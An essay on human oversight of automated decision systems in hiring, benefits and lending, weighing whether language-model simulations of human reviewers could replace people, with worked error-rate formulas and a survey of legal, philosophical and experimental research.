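# Human oversight of automated decisions and whether simulated human feedback can replace it

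## Where people enter an automated decision

An automated decision system is software whose score, rank or classification makes or shapes a decision about a person or a piece of content. Banks use such systems to grant credit, public agencies to check benefit claims, employers to sort job applications, and online platforms to order what their users see. Some use machine learning, and others follow fixed rules written by programmers. Human oversight means that people watch, check and correct these systems. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) reports that the builders of expert systems such as MYCIN and DENDRAL in the 1960s and 1970s tried to minimise human intervention, which they regarded as inefficient or inconsistent. Public failures, including racially biased scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in American criminal justice, changed that, and by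 the mid-2010s many developers wanted human judgment back in the process.

Language models can now imitate human judgments cheaply, so an organisation can replace a person's feedback with simulated feedback, which is a model's prediction of what that person would say. Whether this is a good replacement depends on what the person was doing, and people do quite different things at different points in a decision.

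### One hiring decision from start to finish

For example, an employer might have 1,000 applicants for a sales job, 50 interview places and a scoring tool. The employer uses the tool for ranking (putting cases in order), then uses the ranking for screening (deciding which cases go forward). The top 50 applicants get an interview. An applicant who left paid work for three years to look after a parent is ranked 71st.

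Before anyone applies, someone at the firm must choose a measure of a "good" employee for the software to predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes an employer who wants personable sales staff but has trouble measuring personability, and so settles for predicted sales figures. The employer with 1,000 applicants likewise settles for something easy to count, whether a new hire will still be there after two years. A developer then gathers training data, in this case the files of past hires and the dates they left. The tool uses these data to estimate each new applicant's chance of staying two years, and this estimate is the applicant's score. The number of places, 50, determines the cut-off score. The firm sends out invitations and rejections, and some rejected applicants appeal. The firm keeps records of scores, hires, complaints and departures to retrain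 the tool.

Those records will show how long the firm's new hires stay, but not how long the 950 people without an interview would have stayed. Outside auditors face a related problem. Many organisations screen résumés with general-purpose language models, but auditors lack a large set of résumés with a known correct ranking to test these models against (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*).

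### Four places for a person

People can set the aim, supply judgments for training, review single cases, or hear appeals.

Whoever sets the aim affects the most people, because that choice applies to all 1,000 applicants. According to Passi and Barocas, it can disadvantage a group if the quality the firm wants is spread unevenly across the population, if the firm measures it less accurately for some people, or if the available data predict it less well for them. Poor measurement is especially hard to catch because developers usually test a tool on data with the same kind of labels as the training data, so errors the two share don't show up in the accuracy figures. *FairTargetSim* (2024) presents a simulator in which a user defines a "good" employee in two ways, builds a model on each definition from real psychometric test data, and compares the models for fairness and performance. Few firms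 seem to work this deliberately. In six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, Passi and Barocas found that people negotiated the definition of the problem as they went along, rarely with explicit attention to ethics.

For the two-year aim, the training labels come from payroll records, but many other aims have no such record. If the firm wanted a tool to score cover letters, it would have to ask recruiters to rate old letters or pick the better of two, and the tool would reproduce the pattern in their choices, including any habit of marking down career gaps. Chatbot developers do the same on a large scale. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes how annotators compare pairs of answers and how developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives a higher score to the output people would prefer.

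In case review, a person examines one automated output and has the power to change it. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's output. With only 50 interview places, a recruiter who opens the file at rank 71 and grants an interview overrides the ranking and takes a place from another applicant. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) distinguishes applying a requirement from waiving it. A recruiter who recognises that an unusual career amounts to sales experience is interpreting the evidence and applying the requirement. Letting an applicant through without sales experience changes the rule, and an organisation may reserve that power for a senior administrator.

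Applicants start appeals and can add facts missing from the file. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared expert with statistical prediction, gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Records of past Fridays would not include the injury. An applicant may also explain that the tool misread a date, or what the three years were for. But an appeal happens only if the applicant suspects that something went wrong and takes the trouble to complain.

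### In, on and out of the loop

The usual labels describe how closely a person is involved in each decision. With a human in the loop, a person must act before an automated output takes effect. In an example from datos.gob.es, software at a benefits office drafts the ruling, and an employee checks and signs it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, bank software blocks a suspicious payment, and an analyst can release it. With a human out of the loop, the system runs without a person approving or monitoring its decisions, which may be reasonable for a building's air conditioning. The portal also describes a "human in command", who does not intervene in individual cases but decides the system's purpose, its limits and when to suspend it. In the hiring example, this is the person who sets the aim.

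In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the term more broadly, counting any individual involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. This includes some people whom others would place on the loop, and arguably also someone who reviews a contested decision before it takes effect. The definition doesn't require the person to be competent. The scholars chose it because it matches how lawmakers think, but they call it misleading because people also design the system, select its training data and pose the question it answers. Who counts as in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Every lift passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor, but nobody has been since lift operators left if the task is only to move the cabin between floors.

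Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) found in *Crediting Humans*, their work on consumer lending, that computer scientists mostly use "human in the loop" for people who help train a model, while regulators use it for people who supervise a running one. They propose a definition that covers the whole life of a system but includes only people who significantly influence the quality of its decisions. They also quote the European Commission's much narrower definition, "human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", which the Commission considered neither possible nor desirable.

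If a careful reading takes five minutes, reading all 1,000 applications would take about 83 hours, and reading the top 50 would take a little over four. A firm that reads only the top 50 can truthfully claim that a person approves every interview, even though nobody has read any of the 950 rejected applications, including the one ranked 71st.

Reviewers also differ in how much they can do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end, and involved interaction between person and system. A recruiter who can only approve or reject a finished shortlist is limited to a single action. If the recruiter can also request new scores that ignore a career gap and compare the two lists, the interaction is more involved.

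The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives a more demanding definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025). It defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator in monitoring the system's operations and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene if necessary. The EDPS specifies in a note that an operator is someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. The definition can cover work before deployment, but the EDPS concentrates on the period when the system is running and a person can still stop an output from taking effect. Oversight is "meaningful" if the involvement improves the quality of the decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing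 harm or making them fairer. The two terms overlap heavily, and both depend on results, whereas the definition from Crootof and colleagues requires only that a person be present.

A person can take part in an automated decision and still have little effect on it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that carried different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can have the same effect even where managers allow overrides.

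### Questions of prediction and questions of value

A value-laden decision is one that depends partly on which aims or interests should count, so accurate prediction alone does not settle it. For example, a firm considering a job applicant may predict whether she will stay two years, and if it hires her, it can later check that prediction. But the firm may also have to decide whether a career gap should count against her, which it cannot settle by checking payroll records.

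Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, put the split into a formula. A decision maker chooses an action *x* without knowing the state of the world θ. A prediction *s* changes how likely each state looks, which gives a probability distribution *F*(θ|*s*), and the best action is the one that maximises the expected payoff

∫ *u*(*x*, θ) d*F*(θ|*s*).

Machine learning improves *F*. The function *u* gives the worth of each combination of action and outcome, and the three economists call the effort of working it out "judgment". Their example is a card payment that may be fraudulent. In an illustration with invented numbers, approving a fraud costs the bank €100 and refusing an honest customer costs €5. The bank should refuse whenever the chance of fraud is above 5/105, or about 5%. If refusing an honest customer costs €25, the threshold rises to 20%. The bank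 should therefore refuse a payment with a 10% chance of fraud under the first set of costs but approve it under the second, even though the prediction is the same.

This changes a little when the number of interview places is fixed at 50. If every hire who stays is worth the same to the firm, and every hire who leaves costs it the same, the best list is the 50 applicants most likely to stay, whatever the two amounts are. The firm makes its value judgments earlier, when it chooses to predict who will stay and if it decides to weigh some applicants' interests differently. HIIG's *AI under supervision* (2024), an article from a Berlin institute for internet research, raises the same issue about loans: whether a decision is good may depend on whether it is judged from the viewpoint of the individual, the bank or society.

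Judging a career gap involves a factual question and a value judgment, which are easy to confuse. The factual question is whether people with gaps do worse at work. *BiasLab* (2026), which tested ten language models on statements about hiring, reports no known study that directly establishes whether such people perform equally well once hired. The answers from all ten models leaned towards yes. Even if a study found that people with gaps leave slightly sooner, a firm would still have to decide whether to hold three years of caring for a parent against an applicant. A tool trained on departure dates would lower the applicant's score without anyone at the firm having made that decision.

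None of this is a reason to distrust statistical prediction. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, sets out when statistical rules can be expected to match or beat expert judgment: there are only a few possible outcomes, the expert and the rule work from the same fixed data, and the evaluator scores both on their average over many cases. Recht argues that the rule then does better almost by definition, because its designers choose it to maximise that same average. But somebody has to choose the scoring function in advance. This employer gives one point for each correct forecast of a two-year stay, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer that over sales, or over giving returning carers a chance.

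### What a simulated human would replace

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, called judgment "uniquely human" for the moment, and ended by conjecturing what would happen once AI learned to predict it. Language models have made this a practical matter. A firm can ask a model what its recruiters would say about a three-year gap in a résumé, then check the answer by asking them. This turns a question of value into one of prediction, but the prediction doesn't settle what the recruiters ought to say.

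| Where a person enters | What the person does for the 1,000 applicants | What a simulated human would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | Managers choose "stays two years" over sales or some other goal | Predicted views of managers, staff or applicants on what the tool should look for |
| Supplying judgments for training | Recruiters rate or compare old applications | Ratings from a model that imitates recruiters |
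| Reviewing single cases | A recruiter reads a file and may override its rank | A verdict from a language model that applies the recruiters' criteria |
| Hearing appeals | Someone with authority considers an objection and may reverse the rejection | A prediction of how that person would rule |

The parts needed to automate case review already exist. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) describes earlier work in which software retrieves recruiters' criteria and a language model scores each résumé against them on five components, including skills, work experience and education. The model is an AI judge, a language model instructed to grade or compare outputs as a human evaluator would. In that work, it produces the first score. If an employer also used an AI judge to review that score, the reviewer might be nearly identical to the tool it was reviewing.

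At the other end of the table, the obstacle is the model's lack of authority. A model may correctly predict that the senior administrator would waive a requirement for the applicant at rank 71, but the requirement stands until the administrator waives it or the firm gives the model the power to do so, which is also a person's decision.

At each of the four places, we need to find out whether the person improves the decision and whether a model can do what the person does. *Man and machine* (2026), a study of AI in judicial decisions, similarly distinguishes how well a tool predicts, how it compares with a judge, and what happens when a judge decides with its advice. It warns that an answer to one of these questions does not determine the others. The warning also applies to hiring. A model could perfectly copy a recruiter who approves every shortlist unread, but it would add nothing. If another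 recruiter catches real mistakes by telephoning former employers, a model that predicts that recruiter's verdicts from the file alone will miss those mistakes, however closely it matches the recruiter on ordinary cases.

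## Reasons for keeping a person and reasons for using a substitute

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that people rightly care about the procedure behind a decision as well as its result. He contrasts medical diagnosis with criminal sentencing. Few patients will mind if a machine diagnoses their cancer more accurately than a doctor, but a prison sentence from a machine is more troubling, even if the machine is less biased than the judge.

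There are two kinds of reason for keeping a person. An outcome-based reason is that a person improves the decisions, for instance by catching mistakes. A decider-based reason is that a person ought to be the one who decides, even if a machine would reach the same result. A simulator that always gave the verdict a careful reviewer would have given would remove every outcome-based reason but leave the decider-based ones unchanged. Real simulators are less reliable, but this hypothetical one shows which objections better accuracy could remove.

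### Attention to the individual case

Aristotle wanted judges to treat like cases alike, but he also thought that general rules cannot rightly settle some matters of human behaviour. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) discusses this doubt under the heading of individual justice, the idea that a decision maker should assess people on their own qualities and circumstances rather than by generalising about groups.

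The argument for a human reviewer starts from the premise that people are entitled to have their cases assessed individually. A trained model cannot do this, because it gives the same output to everyone with the same recorded features, based on what happened to earlier people with those features. A reviewer can ask for facts missing from the model's input and weigh mitigating circumstances. Therefore a reviewer should be available, at least for unusual cases.

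Binns argues that more detailed data don't solve the problem. Even models that meet the standard of individual fairness, which requires similar results for people who are similar for the purposes of the task, still sort people into groups, only smaller ones. For example, a hiring tool that records only the length of a career gap treats two applicants with the same sales history alike, even if one spent three years nursing a parent and the other spent them travelling.

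People generalise too, so human review doesn't guarantee individual attention. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports findings that simple decision trees using a few cues accurately model judges' bail decisions. Similarly, a recruiter who rejects everyone with an employment gap gives none of them individual attention. A person can still stop and ask questions, which matters in rare cases like Meehl's professor with the broken leg. But this helps only if reviewers spot real exceptions more often than they imagine them, and a language model can also read an applicant's explanation of a gap. Most of this argument for human review therefore depends on whether it leads to better outcomes.

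Sabera defends a stricter version for criminal justice in *Beyond “Fairness”*, arguing that punishing people based on predictions infringes their right to be treated as individuals, and that no gain in accuracy or fairness makes up for this. But a judge who adds two years to a sentence because of a hunch about future crimes infringes the same right. Sabera's argument therefore limits the grounds for punishment but doesn't settle whether a person or an automated system should decide.

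In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) borrows an example to explain why statistics seem a poor basis for blame. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Someone looking at the screen and someone in another room who knows the 90% figure may both believe it is blue, but only the person looking would have noticed if it had been red. Statistics about people who resemble a suspect have the same defect, because they would be the same if the suspect were innocent. They are less objectionable in a forecast, and most of the public uses of machine learning that Huq discusses are forecasts. A machine can also be given evidence about the individual.

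### Huq's case against a general right to a human decision

European data protection law gives people a qualified right to avoid decisions that software makes alone. Huq concludes that nothing justifies such a right in general. He considers decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail. Because people design all such software, a right to "a human decision" means little unless a person reviews the case after the machine has classified it.

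Huq argues that machines often make fewer errors overall than people on tasks that both can do. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. People then chose where to look, and they found far fewer defective pipes.

The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. A conscientious official investigated and found the error. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but denies that it supports a right to review. He argues that people the agency refused correctly, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, will also appeal, and that reviewers cannot reliably tell them from people refused by mistake. Wealth and social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the merit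 of the case.

Review can then add errors. In an invented example, an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Thirty of the wrongly refused people appeal, along with 170 whom the agency refused correctly. A reviewer who decides 80% of cases correctly will restore 24 deserved benefits and grant 34 undeserved ones, so errors rise from 50 to 60. But if a wrongful payment does one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal does two, total harm falls from 100 units to 86. Huq warns that an undeserved payment also has victims, because the money could have gone to someone in need. Still, his conclusion depends on how bad each kind of error is, and counting them equally is a value judgment.

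Huq also cites evidence from real overrides. After the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom in 2005 to depart from sentencing guidelines, differences between judges grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. Studies found that probation officers' overrides made risk assessments less accurate, though experiments on reviewers in other fields have had more mixed results. Huq would rather spend the money on audits and better data, which correct a fault for everyone, and he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". His argument is persuasive about where most errors come from. But an audit would not have given Taylor her housing assistance, because she needed someone with the power to reopen her file.

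Huq makes a large exception for decisions with an ethical component, which he considers unsuitable for machines. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) similarly objects that machine decisions currently cannot incorporate emotion, morality or value judgments. Huq presents this as a technical limit, and in 2020 he had in mind tools that predict one measurable result. Language models can now produce a reasoned moral verdict on request. To stand, the exception therefore needs a decider-based reason instead, namely that a prediction of someone's moral judgment lacks the authority of that judgment.

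### What a substitute can offer

Nevada planned to use a language tool to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the tool would work from the hearing transcript and the evidence, cutting the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Faster rulings save the state money and help people who need their benefits to pay rent. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, cites backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Without quick machine rulings, some people in these backlogs may wait years for a decision.

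A substitute can also be more consistent. Tasioulas describes research by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein on "noise", their term for unwanted variation in judgments. A judge may be harsher after a football defeat, and some judges are harsher than others all year round. A conventional trained model gives the same answer to the same file until someone retrains it. (A language model that samples its answers at random does so only with fixed settings.)

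Tasioulas objects that some of this variation is legitimate. Judges deciding bail consider the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the defendant's dependants as well as the risk of absconding, and reasonable judges may weigh these differently. But that doesn't help a defendant who is in jail because of which judge was on duty that day. A more practical drawback of consistency is "algorithmic monoculture", which Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) discuss in *The social consequences of AI delegation*. When many decision makers rely on the same algorithm, society may end up worse off even though each of them has become more accurate. The job applicant at rank 71 can try other employers, but if they all use the same model, they may all reject her for the same reason.

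One reason for using a substitute is that there are too many cases for people to review. Clyde (2021) observes in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that a company with enough workers to review every decision properly would not need the automation. Clyde uses this point to argue against human review as a safeguard, but it supports simulated review equally well. A simulated recruiter could read all 950 applications outside the top 50, which no human recruiter reads. For these applicants, the alternative to a model is no reader at all, and even a mediocre model might detect that someone ranked 71st took three years off to care for a parent.

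Scarce human attention also tends to go to people with influence. Levesque (2024) calls this "analog privilege" and gives the example of content moderation, where a select few get human review and everyone else gets bulk automated guesses. Cheap simulated review could give everyone else a second look, though it might also make it easier to reserve human reviewers for premium customers.

Finally, the human reviewer is often in a hurry. Clyde describes content moderators who tick boxes under pressure to work faster, on posts that software has selected for them. Comparing a model with an ideal reviewer would be unfair when the actual reviewer works this way. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposes a test that judges only the product. Under this test, an AI could replace a judge if its written rulings persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human rulings did. This is a reasonable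 test of outcomes, and a good enough simulator would pass it.

### Someone to answer for the decision

When a decision deprives someone of a job, a benefit or their freedom, a person ought to explain it and face the consequences if it was wrong. Software cannot be fired or made to pay damages, so it seems that a person must be responsible for every automated decision, however accurate the software is.

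A person overseeing an automated system can end up blamed for its failures despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles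 Times* blamed "human error" in a front-page headline.

Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that they took most of the blame, rather than the people who had designed the control room, skimped on maintenance or failed to enforce standards. A recruiter who has ten seconds per applicant and can't see the scoring rules is in a similar position to the operators.

The argument survives this objection if the people who must answer for the system are those with power over it. Clyde wants the burden to fall on the executives and engineers who run the system and design the review process, because reviewers get responsibility without authority. On this view, a person must answer for the choice of aim, the decision to use the system and the handling of complaints, but no one has to approve each case. An employer could let a model review all 1,000 applications while a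 named manager remained liable for the result.

### The right to be heard

Tasioulas opens *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* with a passage from Plato about two kinds of doctor. Slave-doctors prescribe without listening or explaining, then rush to the next patient. The doctor who treats free people questions the patient, teaches him what he can, and prescribes nothing without his consent. Plato's speakers agree that the second kind is better.

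The corresponding argument about public decisions is that citizens are equals who owe each other reasons, so an official who imprisons or penalises someone must listen and be open to persuasion. A machine cannot take the official's place because it is not a fellow citizen and has no share in what Tasioulas calls "human solidarity". On this view, Volokh's test is incomplete, because a machine's rulings may match the law without the law having guided anyone in reaching them. Volokh replies that "rule-following is as rule-following does", meaning that a machine follows the law if its rulings match it.

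Huq doubts that human decisions are so respectful. A defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as any algorithm. A welfare claimant may have to expose private troubles to a powerful stranger who dislikes her, and might prefer a machine that doesn't judge. The evidence on what people want is mixed. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which participants complained of indignity and generalisation. Thinking about a decision's automated nature eased some worries about justice but raised others. Huq suspects that the demand for a human is close to an aesthetic preference, which the next generation may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* likewise suggests that the preference may give way.

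This is a good answer to concerns about comfort, but defenders of the right to be heard are making a claim about status. The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan holds that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance partly because they take part in its procedures as equals. Huq admits in a footnote that he may have no complete response to Allan's argument, and says only that he doesn't find it compelling. Measuring accuracy or satisfaction could not settle this disagreement.

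Even if Allan's argument is right, it applies only to institutions that demand obedience. An employer choosing among 1,000 applicants doesn't demand obedience from them, and many human employers have always rejected people without a hearing.

### Forming values by deciding

Some choices seem to have no best answer until someone makes them. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang calls a choice hard when the options can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par" and gives the example of choosing between becoming a physician and becoming an architect.

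Chang argues that these choices are hard for reasons other than missing information, so better predictions would not be enough to settle them. She thinks it is never right to settle a hard choice between two lives by tossing a coin. If people were merely uncertain, or if a relevant concept were vague, nothing about the options would make it wrong to pick at random, so the difficulty must be something else. On her account, people settle such choices by commitment, and what they do in hard choices shapes the values they have afterwards. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives her example of a person choosing a partner. By committing to Harry, you make him the best person to spend your life with, although until then he was on a par with Tom and Dick. You could also drift into life with Harry without committing to anything.

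If that is right, a person who leaves hard choices to a machine loses a way of forming values. The machine also cannot commit on the person's behalf. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that fully autonomous machines cannot settle a choice in this way. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that agents built to optimise several objectives cannot recognise when options are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. Chang proposes designing machines that do recognise hard choices and pass them to people.

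A simulator might still predict what a person would commit to, as some researchers have tried to do with models that vote on people's behalf. But correctly predicting that a student will choose medicine doesn't commit her to it. So the argument holds even if the simulator is perfect, provided one accepts Chang's view that commitment can create reasons, which philosophers dispute.

Commitment works less well for decisions about other people. A recruiter who commits to giving carers a chance may become a more generous person, but the applicants bear the consequences, and another recruiter may commit to the opposite. Tasioulas accepts that the value of choosing for oneself must compete with the demand for equal treatment, especially in public decisions. It makes more sense to commit at the level of the firm's policy, where managers can decide once, for all 1,000 applicants, whether three years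 spent caring should count against anyone. If they adopt whatever a model predicts they would say, they have drifted into a policy without committing to it.

### When the review is a formality

The Nevada plan kept a human referee, who would review each draft and sign it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would revise the draft, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. Disagreeing would therefore create more work than signing, in a process promoted as taking five minutes.

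If the same referee heard the claimant and formed a view before opening the draft, the tool may only be saving some typing. But if the referee first sees the case in those five minutes, nobody with power over the decision has listened to the claimant. The referee has signed a ruling they barely controlled, which is how a moral crumple zone arises. Signing the default option is also closer to what Chang calls drifting than to commitment. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say the question is whether reviewers have the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the output, and this referee has almost none of these.

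Decider-based reasons give hardly any support to perfunctory review, though people often use them to defend it. They can also count against it, since a claimant who believes that an official has weighed her case is less likely to ask for a real hearing. An openly automated ruling, with an appeal to someone who has time to listen, would respect her more. Adam-Prassl (2026) goes further in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concluding that the right has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should find other ways to foster human agency.

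Even a bored reviewer provides a modest benefit. Huq notes that requiring a person slows an institution down and makes each use of its power more expensive, giving the example of drones that could kill without a human decision. The delay may be useful when the power is dangerous, but it may also harm people who are waiting for money. It shrinks as review gets faster, since a five-minute ruling takes one thirty-sixth of the staff time of a three-hour one.

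## What a human reviewer adds to an automated decision

A reviewer can correct an automated system's mistakes, but can also overturn outputs that were right. Whether review reduces errors overall depends on how often the reviewer does each and on how often the system is wrong.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose software decides benefit claims and gets a share *e* of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and overturns a share *f* of the right ones. On average, review removes *c*·*e* errors per claim and adds *f*·(1 − *e*), so the net gain is

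*c*·*e* − *f*·(1 − *e*).

This is positive only if *e* is greater than *f*/(*c* + *f*), the break-even error rate.

A reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong decisions and overturns 5% of right ones reduces the total number of errors only if the tool gets more than about 7.7% of its decisions wrong. This break-even rate is 0.05/0.65. The table shows the results when this reviewer checks 1,000 claims from each of two tools.

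| | Tool wrong 10% of the time | Tool wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 60 | 30 |
| Right decisions the reviewer overturns | 45 | 47.5 |
| Errors after review | 85 | 67.5 |

Review removes 15 errors with the less accurate tool and adds 17.5 with the more accurate one, although the reviewer is equally skilled in both cases. This is because the better tool leaves fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions that the reviewer might wrongly overturn. Reviewing its decisions reduces errors only if the reviewer overturns fewer than about 3.2% of the correct ones. An agency that buys more accurate software without changing its review process may therefore not notice that review has started to add errors.

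The break-even rate depends only on the ratio of *c* to *f*. Someone who changed decisions at random would have equal values of *c* and *f*, and would help only if the tool was wrong more than half the time. So a large number of overrides doesn't show that review is working. The formula also explains why appeals added errors in the earlier invented example. That reviewer decided 80% of cases correctly, so *c* was 80%, *f* was 20% and the break-even rate was 20%, but only 15% of the appeals (30 out of 200) concerned a wrong decision.

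This calculation counts every error equally. If the reviewer checks only refusals, each correction restores a deserved benefit and each mistake grants an undeserved one. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal twice as harmful as a wrongful payment should use *f*/(2*c* + *f*) instead, which lowers the break-even rate from 7.7% to 4%. The same reviewer is then worth having even if only 5% of refusals are wrong.

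### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias lowers the share of errors that a reviewer corrects. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of mistake it causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it.

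*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives two examples of commission errors from policing. In London, officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in an experiment, where incorrect support from a supposed AI system swayed participants' judgments of defendants. Experts can be misled too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

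People can also distrust a tool without good reason, for instance by ignoring it after seeing one mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. This distrust raises *f* because reviewers reject good advice along with bad. Green reports that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and that they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A judge may have information about a defendant that the tool lacks, so an override isn't proof of unwarranted distrust. But a racial gap at the same score suggests that some of these overrides added bias.

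According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, research on automation bias has mostly covered diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in a cockpit, where a person could in principle check the answer. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly covered forecasts of what people will do, where every forecaster is sometimes wrong and each mistake can put users off. Hiring and lending tools make forecasts, but people still often deferred to them in the experiments described below.

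The two tendencies affect the formula differently. If deference makes a reviewer change half as many outputs of both kinds, *c* and *f* both halve. The break-even rate stays the same, but review does half as much good or harm. Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice is worse, because it lowers *c* and raises *f*. Green interprets the research as showing that people tend to make both mistakes because they are bad at judging which outputs to trust.

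### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper averaged results across experiments with different measures by using Hedges' *g*, which expresses each difference in units of standard deviation.

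People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An agency deciding whether to give its officials a tool should compare the combination with people alone, while an agency that already has a tool and is deciding whether to pay reviewers should compare it with the tool alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with tasks from one study that used the same experimental design for each. The AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people and 69% for people with AI. The AI was also 73% accurate at identifying birds, but people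 were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with AI.

Since the AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks, the difference must come from *c* and *f*. People raised accuracy on birds by 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors (17/27). On hotel reviews, they must have introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, review becomes less useful as AI overtakes people at more tasks, because reviewers have fewer errors to find and may also be worse at finding them, an effect the table above leaves out.

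These are averages over very different experiments, and much of the variation between them is unexplained. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, where people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In tasks such as writing or making images, they did slightly better together, but the gain was not statistically significant. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also the usual arrangement in case review. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

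### Willing to use it, but less accurate

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people use an algorithm more willingly if they can change its output, and whether their changes help. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American high school students on a standardised maths test. For each student, they saw nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject. They could choose an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers also matched the two sources so that their estimates hardly differed.

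One group had to submit the algorithm's estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it. Allowing adjustments raised the share of participants who chose the algorithm from 66% to 73%. It also made participants more confident in their answers but slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 for the group that couldn't adjust the estimate.

A difference of 0.6 percentiles hardly matters in practice. How participants handled the worst estimates is more worrying if reviewers are supposed to catch serious errors. They adjusted 60% of the estimates that were off by at least 26 percentiles, but 64% of the rest. When they did adjust a very wrong estimate, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the others. They changed most of the estimates rather than rubber-stamping them, but their changes had little to do with where the errors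 were.

This is less surprising given that the participants had the same nine facts as the model. A student who did far better than the model predicted usually differed in some way the profile didn't record, so careful reading would have done little to reveal the error. Even so, when Sele and Chugunova asked how often a person should stay in the loop for important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), the average answer was 75.

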